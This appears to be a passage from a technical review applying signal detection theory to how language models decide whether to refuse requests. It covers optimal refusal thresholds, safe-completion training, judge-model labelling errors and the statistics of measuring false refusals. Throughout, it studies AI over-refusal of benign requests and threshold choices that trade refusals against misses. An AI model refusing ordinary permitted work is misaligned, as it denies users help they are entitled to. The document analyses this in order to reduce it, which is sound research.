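The main results in all these refusal experiments come from open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Many of the models started with no safety training, or with that training removed. A large model may already represent distinctions that a small one has to learn. If so, training on near-miss pairs would mostly change how the large model uses those distinctions.

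The training and test material overlap for FalseReject, as well as in the contrastive method's use of XSTest. FalseReject's source prompts came from collections that included XSTest, OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench, and Zhang and colleagues then used two of those three as tests. Better scores on OR-Bench may therefore partly reflect training on similar subjects.

Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by looking for set words and phrases such as "Sorry", as did *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. This check counts a polite explanation of why a request is dangerous as an answer. A method that changes the wording of refusals could therefore appear to reduce false refusals when it has only made them harder to detect.

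Tests on new kinds of hazard are scarce, and most cover only one type of error. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of Kumar and colleagues' training prompts, and harmful replies to such prompts fell from 24.2% with random order to 3.8% with their full method. They didn't report false refusals of harmless security questions. López-Ávila and colleagues saw refusals spread from politics to harm in general, but the same model refused three quarters of XSTest's harmless questions. None of these studies trained a model on near-miss pairs from one subject and measured both error rates on pairs from another.

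## Choosing the threshold

Nearly every training method described so far moved the threshold for refusing, usually as a side effect. Developers still have to decide where it should be. Signal detection theory has a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how rare harmful requests are, how bad each kind of error is, and how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The formula

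Suppose a model has evidence x about a request. Answering risks a miss and refusing risks a false refusal, so refusing is the better choice when:

P(hazard | x) × cost of a miss > P(benign | x) × cost of a false refusal

Each cost is the extra harm compared with the right response. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this request is a hazard equal the odds for requests in general multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often hazards produce evidence x than benign requests do. The model should therefore refuse when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

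β = [P(benign) / P(hazard)] × [cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss]

With two bell curves of equal width that peak at −d'/2 and +d'/2, the likelihood ratio at x is exp(d' × x). The best cut-off therefore satisfies:

ln β = d' × c

Landy derives the same rule and notes that on this logarithmic scale, the effects of how rare the target is and how bad the errors are add together. The two effects often oppose each other. Bombs are rare, which raises the amount of evidence an airport screener should need before acting, but missing one would be a disaster, which lowers it.

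Suppose one request in 10,000 is a hazard, a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, and d' is 2.9. Then β is 9,999 ÷ 1,000, or about 10, and c is 2.30 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.79. The model refuses 74% of hazards and 1.2% of benign requests. Only about 0.6% of its refusals are correct, yet any other threshold would do more harm overall. A request exactly at this threshold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a hazard, so the model should refuse many requests that are almost certainly benign.

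The table shows the best threshold under other assumptions, for a million requests of which 100 are hazards. The harm of a miss is expressed as the number of false refusals that would be equally bad.

| Cost of a miss | d' | Best c | Hazards answered | Benign requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.59 | 55 | 1,200 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.28 | 65 | 14,700 | 0.2% |
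| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.79 | 26 | 12,400 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.58 | 8 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0.00 | 7 | 73,500 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | −0.79 | 1 | 256,000 | 0.04% |

The three rows with a cost of 1,000 show how the total cost falls as discrimination improves. Answering every request would cost 100,000 units. The best threshold reduces this to about 79,000 when d' is 1.8, 38,000 when it is 2.9 and 13,000 when it is 4.0. A weak detector therefore helps little with rare hazards, however carefully its developer sets the threshold. Raising d' from 1.8 to 2.9, about the difference that López-Ávila and colleagues found when they added benign counterparts, halves the total cost and reduces both kinds of error.

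### When nobody knows the costs

The expected harm from a miss is the chance that the answer leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened, multiplied by the size of that harm. For a question about picking locks, a developer can make a reasonable guess at both. For help with a pathogen, either figure could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. With a d' of 2.9, two estimates of expected harm that differ by a factor of 100 put the best threshold 1.6 standard deviations apart. In the table, the lower estimate leads to refusing 1.2% of benign requests, and the higher one leads to refusing 26%.

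Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't settle the matter, because the worst case dominates the average. If there is a 99% chance that a miss does 1,000 units of harm and a 1% chance that it does a million, the average is about 11,000, and the best c falls from 0.79 to about zero. Giving an unlikely disaster that much weight may be right for a pandemic, but anyone can justify refusing nearly everything by imagining a large enough disaster. The other side of the ratio, the harm from a wrong refusal, can be large too, since delaying work on a vaccine also leads to deaths.

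A developer can at least work backwards from a threshold to how much worse a miss must be than a false refusal to justify it. Model A in the earlier comparison refused 90% of hazards and 30% of benign requests. If one request in 10,000 is a hazard, that threshold is best only if a miss is about 20,000 times as bad as a false refusal. People who can't say what the ratio should be may still be able to say whether 20,000 is absurdly high for questions about balloons or too low for questions about smallpox. The right ratio will differ between subjects, so one threshold for all of them will be wrong for most. Anthropic's safety margin for cybersecurity requests is an example of a threshold choice made for one subject.

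The threshold should also depend on who is asking, if the developer has good evidence about that. In a September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training the model to refuse more, and to cover more dual-use risks, for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If one request in 100 from flagged users were a hazard, instead of one in 10,000, the best c in the example would fall from 0.79 to −0.80. The model would then refuse about a quarter of flagged users' innocent questions, so careless flagging would hurt them.

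The formula treats each request as a separate event, but attackers can try again. If a model refuses 74% of harmful requests and each rewording is an independent attempt, an attacker who tries four times has about a 70% chance of getting an answer. Counting attempts by the same account would help more than a small change in the threshold.

### What people do when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images often miss targets that seldom appear. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40% just by making targets rarer. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people demand much more evidence before reporting a target, but had no consistent effect on their ability to distinguish targets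 from non-targets. Professionals showed the effect as much as novices did. The true shift in how much evidence people demand may be smaller than the average, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, bringing the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the study, a difference that could be due to chance.

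Converted to the terms used here, c was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the study. d' was lower in the clinic, at 1.4 compared with 1.8, though 50 cancers are too few to be sure of that difference. The clinic and the study differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but the threshold moved in the direction the formula gives.

The size of the move is harder to defend. If each kind of error did as much harm in the clinic as in the study, lowering the share of cancers from 50% to 1% should have raised c by nearly three standard deviations, but c rose by less than half of one. The clinic's threshold is best if a missed cancer is about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, and the study's is best if it is less than twice as bad. Part of this gap could be because no patient's treatment depended on the study, but probably no one chose either ratio.

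Airport screening has the same problem. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners looked at five sets of X-rays. They found more weapons in the fourth set, which contained many, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again. But this remedy seems to work by moving the threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven attempts to reduce misses and reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but that they also increased false alarms.

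The problem may be worse at the low rates relevant to AI misuse. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-search game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### Concepts that widen

Other experiments found the opposite shift. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Neither warning them nor paying them to be consistent prevented this. In another experiment, people acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

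Feedback explains much of the conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues had people judge whether dots were blue, with and without being told whether each answer was right. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, people with feedback called fewer dots blue and people without it called more dots blue, while d' hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people with feedback notice their growing share of false alarms and become stricter about what counts as blue, while people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate by saying it more.

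A reviewer who reads mostly harmless requests and never learns which labels were right resembles the participants who got no feedback. Such a reviewer might start to label milder and milder requests as harmful, and a model trained on those labels would learn the wider definition. The risk is less certain than the dot results suggest, because Caruso and colleagues found that in several realistic search tasks, withholding feedback removed the usual shift but did not reverse it.

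An expert's threshold is therefore a poor standard to copy, because it can shift unintentionally with the mix of cases, the feedback and the setting. Experts can instead rank requests by danger or record facts about them, as Saebo and colleagues' specialists did. The developer can then set the threshold using a stated weight for each kind of error and an estimated base rate. Reviewers should see a fixed mix of cases, including some with known answers, to keep their labels consistent.

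### Correcting for the training mix

Training can set a threshold without anyone choosing it. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through the data. The network ranked the numbers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.96. But when they tested it on data where that category was rare, it identified all of the common cases and only 61% of the rare ones. Models trained for accuracy tend to favour the more common category unless the developer gives more weight to the rare one.

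A safety dataset that is half hazards creates the opposite problem. A classifier trained on it learns a 50% prior that any request is a hazard. If it refuses whenever the estimated probability of a hazard exceeds 50%, its β is 1 and its c is zero. In the worked example, it would answer 7 hazards in a million requests instead of 26, but refuse 73,500 benign requests instead of 12,400. The total cost would be about 81,000 units, more than twice the minimum.

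If the classifier's probabilities are accurate for its training mix, the correction takes one line:

real odds = classifier's odds × (real ratio of hazards to benign requests ÷ ratio in training)

An estimate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. With one real hazard in 10,000 requests, the corrected odds are 19 to 9,999, or about 1 to 530. The system should still refuse, because a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal. It should answer when the classifier's estimate is below 91%, where the uncorrected odds equal the β of 10. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 91% corrects for the base rate and the relative harm of the two errors without retraining.

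A chat model that writes its own refusals has no threshold that its developer can set directly. The developer can instead weight each benign example β times as heavily as each hazardous one in the training loss (here, β = 10). The developer can also change the mix of training examples or adjust the system prompt, which shifts the threshold less predictably.

The correction assumes that harmful and benign requests in training resemble real ones and differ only in their proportions. Near-miss pairs break this assumption by design, because their benign halves look far more dangerous than ordinary questions. A threshold chosen on such pairs could be much too strict or too lenient for real traffic. It makes more sense to use the pairs to teach the model the distinction, then choose the threshold on a separate sample of real requests. That sample must be large, since 250 benign prompts are too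 few to reliably tell a 1% refusal rate from a 2% one. With enough data, the developer can weight the errors by severity, add them up at each possible threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total, without assuming that the scores follow bell curves.

The mix of harmful and harmless text can matter after training too. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), Llama 3 had to pick out the harmful sentences in a long text. When harmful sentences made up more of the text, it found a larger share of them but also became more inclined to call harmless sentences harmful. A developer who uses a judge model to label requests in batches should check whether a request gets the same label when the other requests in the batch change.

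### More than two responses

A single threshold forces every doubtful request into one of two responses, but a model can also give part of an answer. To choose between several responses, the developer estimates what each would cost for a benign request and for a hazard. Suppose the costs are as follows:

| Response | Cost if the request is benign | Cost if it is a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 1,000 |
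| Safe partial answer | 0.3 | 50 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 |

A full answer is then best if the chance of a hazard is below about 1 in 3,200, a refusal is best if it is above about 1 in 70, and a partial answer is best in between. With a d' of 2.9, this reduces the total loss from 38,000 units to 27,000 and cuts outright refusals of benign requests from 12,400 to about 800. The model is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but its mistakes are less serious.

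The gain from offering a partial answer depends on how much help it withholds. If it gave an attacker half as much help as a full answer, it would be the best choice only when the chance that the request is harmful is between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 700, and would hardly be worth having.

The same calculation applies to other responses. Passing a request to a weaker model gives honest users a somewhat worse answer and attackers less help. A clarifying question is worth asking only if the reply is likely to change what the model does. Human reviewers can use evidence that isn't in the text, but review is slow and requires someone to read a private request.

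### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial help. As an example of the older approach's flaw, it describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical figures for setting off a firework charge from a distance. The model gave full details when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was blunter, even though the figures had the same possible uses both times.

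**Safe-completion training** judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. It has two stages:

1. The model learns from examples that apply a written safety policy and choose one of three responses: a full answer, a high-level answer that stays within the policy, or a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives.
2. In reinforcement learning, each reply earns a reward equal to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1.

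A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help the user. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal, so the model can still get a good reward when it has to withhold what the user asked for.

This reward has no equivalent of the 1,000 to 1 ratio in the example, because a catastrophic answer earns zero, the same as a useless one. Suppose a full answer would score 1 for helpfulness and a cautious one 0.5. If the full answer has a probability q of being a severe violation, its expected reward is 1 − q, which is higher than the cautious answer's until q reaches 50%. The extra caution has to come from the policy, which must count an answer as a violation even when only a few of the people asking would misuse it. The test in OpenAI's policy is whether a reply would materially lower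 the barrier to harm. Someone still has to decide how much detail that allows, so the threshold now applies to the answer instead of the request.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal that adds safety information scores 2, so a model could gain a point without giving any of the help the user wanted.

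Human reviewers, who did not know which model wrote each reply, rated 90% of the new version's replies safe and 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. These ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores because the reviewers used their own judgement rather than OpenAI's policy.

The failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference, but the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction. Counting safe and unsafe replies would not show this improvement, because a vague hint and a complete recipe would each count as one unsafe reply.

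### How safe partial answers are

Later work has found that partial help can still be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* sorted 20 models' replies to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. High-level answers on the original topic were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions, because they could reveal how something works or where it is weak. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. Models also stayed safe more consistently on requests for plans and procedures than on requests for explanations or troubleshooting, where the danger is less obvious.

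A partial answer may not be a deliberate safety measure. Weidener and colleagues examined 540 partial answers to dual-use biology prompts, from models that seldom refused outright but often gave incomplete help. Only 32.4% of these answers cited safety, dual use or biosecurity as a reason. The rest may have been incomplete for another reason, such as a lack of knowledge, in which case a more capable model might fill the gaps.

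A more cautious approach, *ALTSTEER* (2026), aims to leave the refusal boundary where it is while steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. Better refusals also affect where the boundary should be. By the formula, if a better refusal halves the loss to a benign user, β halves too and the best c in the example falls by 0.24, which can justify refusing slightly more often.

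### Routing uncertain requests

Human review is too expensive for every request, so a developer needs a way to pick out the doubtful ones. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can help by predicting their own refusals. Four models saw 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, along with paraphrases. Each model predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then received the same request in a new conversation.

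Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time. It gave the highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. Only about 80% of the rest were right, so reviewing those requests would catch many of the cases in which the model's behaviour is unpredictable.

The method depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Share of predictions at top confidence | Accuracy at top confidence | Accuracy of the rest |
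|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 98.3% | about 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 96.4% | about 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 76.3% | about 94% |

Llama predicted too many refusals, and its predictions were less accurate when it was most confident. Sending its low-confidence requests for review would therefore pick out the wrong ones. Its d', which measures how well its predictions separated refusals from compliance, was still almost the same as Sonnet 4.5's (3.29 versus 3.25).

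The model in this experiment predicted whether it would refuse a request, not whether the request was harmful. A model that always refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon can predict that refusal with complete confidence, so routing by confidence would never send the question to a reviewer. The method can find inconsistent decisions, but it misses mistakes the model makes every time. Before relying on it, a developer should use expert labels to check that low-confidence requests contain a disproportionate share of the missed harmful requests and false refusals.

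Confidence also needs to be defined differently when a miss would be very harmful. In the worked example, the hardest requests to decide on have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hazards. A system that sent only requests with a chance near 50% for review would answer or refuse all of these directly.

Reviewers would also face the low-prevalence problem. If they checked every refusal in the worked example, they would read about 12,500 of every million requests, and 74 of those would be hazards. At five minutes each, the reviews would take more than 1,000 hours, and a reviewer would see a real hazard about once every 14 hours. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases into normal work to measure how many cancers their radiologists miss. The same audit would work for request reviewers, and immediate feedback on the inserted cases could help keep their thresholds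 from drifting.

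## Testing whether discrimination improved

A developer who has trained a model on near-miss pairs needs a test that could show the training didn't help. A developer who chooses the test requests or defines a refusal after seeing the results can nearly always find a combination that shows progress, so most decisions about the test have to be made beforehand.

### Decisions to make before training

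The developer writes down the policy, the test requests and their labels, and doesn't change them afterwards. The plan should also name the main comparison and the smallest gain that would count as success. Weidener and colleagues, for example, froze their prompts and chose their statistical tests before running any model. As a control, they put 15 clearly hazardous prompts to each of 19 models five times. Three models each refused only one of their 75 attempts. Because these models refuse almost nothing, a low false-refusal rate doesn't show that they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

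One set of test requests isn't enough, because a model can do well on any single set for the wrong reason:

| Test set | What a gain would rule out |
|---|---|
| New pairs on the training topics, from the training pipeline | The model only memorised its training pairs |
| Pairs on the same topics, from other writers or another pipeline | It learned quirks of the pipeline's writing |
| Pairs on topics absent from training | It learned a rule that works only on the training topics |
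| Hazards in ordinary wording and benign requests in alarming wording | It relies on alarming words |
| A random sample of real requests | It does well only on artificial prompts |

Training a model on correctly labelled examples of one kind of text can make it worse at judging another kind. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied whether language models can tell German texts written by people from those written by AI. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data improved its answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, the same training reversed its answers, so that it tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. A test on news alone would have shown only the improvement.

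The developer should compare the trained model with a control model trained for the same number of steps without the near-miss pairs. Comparing it only with the original model is not enough, because even training on ordinary harmless prompts can lower d', as it did in the jailbreak experiments by Gupta, Shah and Zhang. Training each version several times with different random seeds also matters, because an interval calculated from test requests does not account for variation between training runs.

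### Collecting the answers

A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging by a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three replies per prompt for benchmarks and ten for deployment decisions. Setting the temperature (the randomness in word choice) to zero reduced the problem in that study but did not remove it.

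The average refusal rate over several replies to each request is the best estimate of how often a user will be refused. For harmful requests, the tester should also report how many the model answered at least once, because an attacker can retry.

Extra replies to the same request do not count as extra requests. If a model always treats a given request the same way, five replies give no more information than one. Counting them as five separate requests would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

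Testers also have to decide whether to test the bare model or the finished product. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares the same companies' chatbots through the interface for software developers and through the consumer app. The chatbots gave direct answers to 80% of high-risk questions through the developer interface and 48% through the app. Testing the bare model is the right way to find out what training changed, provided that the system prompt stays the same, but only testing the finished product measures what users get.

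### Calculating d' and its uncertainty

The report should start with the hit rate and the false-refusal rate. If the hit rate rose and the false-refusal rate fell by more than chance would explain, the model discriminates better at that operating point. This conclusion doesn't depend on assuming bell curves, because moving the threshold alone can only move both rates in the same direction. If both rates rose or both fell, the tester needs d' and c to separate a change in discrimination from a shift in the threshold.

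The overall refusal rate is a poor measure of discrimination. Among the models Weidener and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts, including most of the benign ones. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by refusal rate but had the largest gap between its refusal rates for dual-use and benign prompts. That gap is also an imperfect measure because it changes with the threshold. For a model with a d' of 2.9, raising the threshold c from 0 to 0.79 shrinks the gap from 85 to 73 percentage points, even though discrimination stays the same.

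The usual adjustment for rates of exactly 0 or 1 is the **log-linear correction**, which adds half a refusal to each count and one request to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (hazards + 1)

F = (false refusals + 0.5) / (benign requests + 1)

The tester should apply the correction to every model, not just to those with perfect scores. The correction makes d' finite, but the value of d' then depends on the number of requests in the test. A model that makes no errors gets a d' of 4.3 on 30 requests of each kind and 6.6 on 1,000 of each. Even a model with no false refusals in 250 requests could have a true false-refusal rate of about 1.2%.

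The standard error of d' follows from the ordinary standard errors of the two rates. If φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, then:

SE(d') ≈ √[ H(1 − H) / (n₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₀ φ(z(F))²) ]

Here n₁ is the number of hazards and n₀ the number of benign requests. The standard error of c is half as large.

The model that López-Ávila and colleagues trained with benign counterparts had a hit rate (H) of 0.877 on 1,539 harmful requests and a false-refusal rate (F) of 0.042 on 1,539 harmless ones. The hit rate contributes 2.6/1,539 to the sum and the false-refusal rate contributes 5.0/1,539. The square root of the total is 0.07. The table shows how the uncertainty would grow if the same rates came from a smaller test.

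| Requests per side | Standard error of d' | 95% interval for a d' of 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,539 | 0.07 | 2.8 to 3.0 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 2.4 to 3.4 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 1.9 to 3.9 |

With 30 requests of each kind, even the gain of 1.05 that López-Ávila and colleagues measured would be within the range expected by chance. At their error rates, a developer needs about 400 requests of each kind for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.5.

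The formula treats all requests as independent, but the requests in a near-miss pair are related. It also doesn't account for both models answering the same requests. A **bootstrap** handles both problems. A program draws pairs at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It keeps each pair's requests and both models' replies together, then recalculates the change in d' and c. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

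Zhang and colleagues kept each request's two answers together in this way in their study of blank images. Laubrock went further and kept together every text derived from the same original. If a test has 40 pairs on each of ten topics, drawing whole topics gives a more realistic idea of how the model would do on an eleventh topic.

A single item can dominate the average for a small group. *Beyond Simulations* reports that GPT-5.1 gave direct answers an average of 14% of the time to six questions about suicide that clinicians had rated as very high risk. Nearly all of that average came from one question, which the model answered directly 81% of the time. Asking the same six questions more often would make the average look more precise without making it a better guide to other questions.

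### Tracing the real ROC curve

A d' calculated from one pair of rates depends on the assumption of bell curves. Tracing the real ROC curve avoids that assumption but requires a graded score for every request. A safety classifier supplies this score directly. For a chat model, the tester can sample ten or more replies to each request and use the share that are refusals as the score.

Mishra and colleagues used a quicker score, the total probability that the model would begin its reply with one of eight common refusal openings, such as "Sorry". This score could miss refusals if training has taught the model to explain why it is refusing without using a stock phrase, so counting refusals in sampled replies is a safer way to compare models before and after such training.

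Suppose a model gives these scores to four near-miss pairs:

| Topic | Hazard | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Stalking | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fraud | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lock-picking | 0.30 | 0.10 |

To trace the curve, the tester lowers the cut-off step by step and counts the harmful and benign requests the model refuses at each setting. Each pair of counts gives one point on the curve. At a cut-off of 0.70, the model refuses two of the four harmful requests and no benign ones. At 0.50, it refuses three harmful requests and one benign one, and at 0.30 it refuses all four harmful requests and two benign ones.

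**Pair accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the hazard scores above its benign twin, and it can differ from AUC. With the same scores, the hazard scores higher in all four pairs, so pair accuracy is 100%. AUC compares every hazard with every benign request, and the hazard scores higher in only 13 of those 16 comparisons, so AUC is 0.81. No single threshold classifies all eight requests correctly, because the topic raises or lowers both scores in a pair together.

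If ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, the equal-variance model gives:

pair accuracy = Φ( d' / √(2(1 − ρ)) )

Pair accuracy equals AUC only when ρ is zero, as it would be if each pair consisted of a harmful and a benign request drawn at random. With a d' of 1.0 and a ρ of 0.75, pair accuracy is 92% but AUC is 76%. Reporting only pair accuracy would therefore greatly overstate how well the model judges requests one at a time. The gap is also useful because it suggests that separate thresholds for each topic would help.

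Most of the ROC curve has little practical importance, because a general-purpose assistant can't refuse 30% of benign requests. The important measure is how many harmful requests it catches at a false-refusal rate of around 1%, and detectors with similar AUCs can differ greatly at that rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes two detectors built on the activations of the same small Qwen model, with AUCs of 0.975 and 0.988. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one caught 65% of harmful prompts and the other 83%.

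A fair comparison sets both models to the same false-refusal rate and compares how often they refuse harmful requests. Estimating a 1% false-refusal rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 10,000 benign requests. The tester should choose the refusal cut-off on one set of requests and test the model on another, or the result will overstate the model's performance.

Mishra and colleagues compared the models' own refusals with detectors set to the same false-alarm rate. A detector that read activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the refusals. But part of the detector's advantage came from their phrase-matching program, which had miscounted some refusals as answers.

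### Errors by the judge model

Testers with thousands of replies to label usually use a judge model to identify refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth used Llama-3.1-8B, which was given only the reply and sorted it into one of six types. A human rater labelled 105 of the replies, and the model's labels matched on 72 (68.6%, kappa 0.56). Most disagreements were over replies that withheld something and offered a safe alternative. The rater found 27 of these, and the model gave the same label to only five.

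That figure is less worrying for d', which depends only on whether a reply is a refusal. The published counts imply that the automated labels identified 18 of the 21 replies the rater called refusals, but also marked between 7 and 11 of the other 84 as refusals. The labels and the rater therefore agreed on whether a reply was a refusal in 87% to 90% of cases. A later review of the disagreements found that the rater was sometimes wrong, as were the automated labels.

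Other judges do about as well. Joad and colleagues found that the classifier WildGuard agreed with the majority of three people on 89.5% of replies to XSTest. Any two of those people agreed with each other on 90% to 95% of the replies, so a judge probably couldn't do much better.

If the judge's error rates are known, a formula from 1978 can correct for them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as:

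true rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the refusal rate measured by the judge, q₁ is the share of real refusals it labels correctly, and q₀ is the share of real answers it labels correctly. The tester applies the formula separately to harmful and benign requests.

Suppose the judge marks 80% of a model's responses to hazards and 10% of its responses to benign requests as refusals, and that q₁ is 18/21 and q₀ is 77/84, the more favourable reading of Gupta and Tanwisuth's check. Correcting for the judge's errors raises the refusal rate on hazards to 93%. It lowers the rate on benign requests to 2%, because most of the apparent false refusals were the judge's mistakes. With both corrections, d' rises from 2.1 to 3.5.

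The accuracy of such a large correction depends on the sample used to estimate the error rate. Seven errors in 84 replies are consistent with a true error rate of 4% to 16%, so the corrected false-refusal rate could be anything from zero to about 7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore calculates intervals that include the uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

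The tester also needs separate human-labelled samples for the old model and the new one. Reusing one sample assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both, and training that changes the wording of refusals could easily make those rates differ. A few hundred replies from each model, split between hazardous and benign requests, is a reasonable start. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer (2026)* corrects each side of its comparison separately and concludes that 48 labelled replies per side are too few for a precise result.

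These samples should be random. For *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), people checked 25 replies that a panel of judge models had labelled "refusal" and 25 that it had labelled "answer". They agreed with all of the "answer" labels but only 20 of the "refusal" labels. A sample chosen by label measures how often each label is right, not the q₁ and q₀ that the formula needs. The 80% accuracy of the "refusal" labels would also be lower on benign requests, where real refusals are rarer.

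A tester who can't get a good human-labelled sample can still at least calculate how much judge error would erase the result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* does this for three effects, each based on 600 labels. Changing seven labels would erase the smallest effect, and changing 50 would erase the largest.

In the same exercise, López-Ávila and colleagues' gain of 1.05 would almost disappear if all four of their rates were wrong by four percentage points in the least favourable direction, and would become a small loss at five points. This is a harsh standard, because the judge would have to make opposite mistakes on the two models. But the judge, WildGuard, had also selected the refusals used in training, so the models may have learned to refuse in a style that it recognises easily. Labels from people or an unrelated judge would show whether the gain is real.

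Using a second judge is an easy way to check for quirks in the first. Zhang and colleagues' two judges agreed on 95.3% of about 86,000 answers, and wherever both found a clear shift in the threshold, they agreed on its direction.

Judges are less reliable at labeling whether a reply is harmful than whether it is a refusal. *PowerBench* (2026) had five people check its judge's labels. The judge agreed with them about refusals roughly as well as they agreed with one another, but not about harmfulness, so the paper leaves out its harmfulness results. None of the six judges it tried did well enough on harmfulness. Errors may also be more common on high-risk questions, where they matter most. In the comparison of chatbot apps, the judge matched human labels on 96% of replies overall but only 90% of replies to high-risk questions.

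### Comparing the model with experts

Calling a model "expert-like" means little unless a test could show that the claim is false. In a fair test, domain experts and the model judge the same requests, one at a time, from the same text. The correct labels must come from someone else, such as a separate panel with more information about each case, because experts who wrote the labels themselves would get a perfect score by definition.

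The model should then have to meet three conditions, with the margins fixed in advance:

- **Sensitivity.** Its d' is not below the experts' average by more than a small margin, such as 0.3, even at the lower end of the interval for the difference.
- **Threshold.** Its c falls within the range of the individual experts, after everyone has received the same policy and the same statement of how bad each error is.
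- **Errors.** Its mistakes fall on the same requests as an expert's about as often as two experts' mistakes coincide.

The last condition catches a model that matches the experts' score but misses hazards that any expert would notice. Kappa can measure how much the model's mistakes overlap with an expert's beyond chance. Suppose the model and an expert are each right on 90% of requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of requests (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. The tester compares this with the kappa between two experts. Biederman and Shiffrar similarly checked whether novices and professional chick sexers found the same pictures hard.

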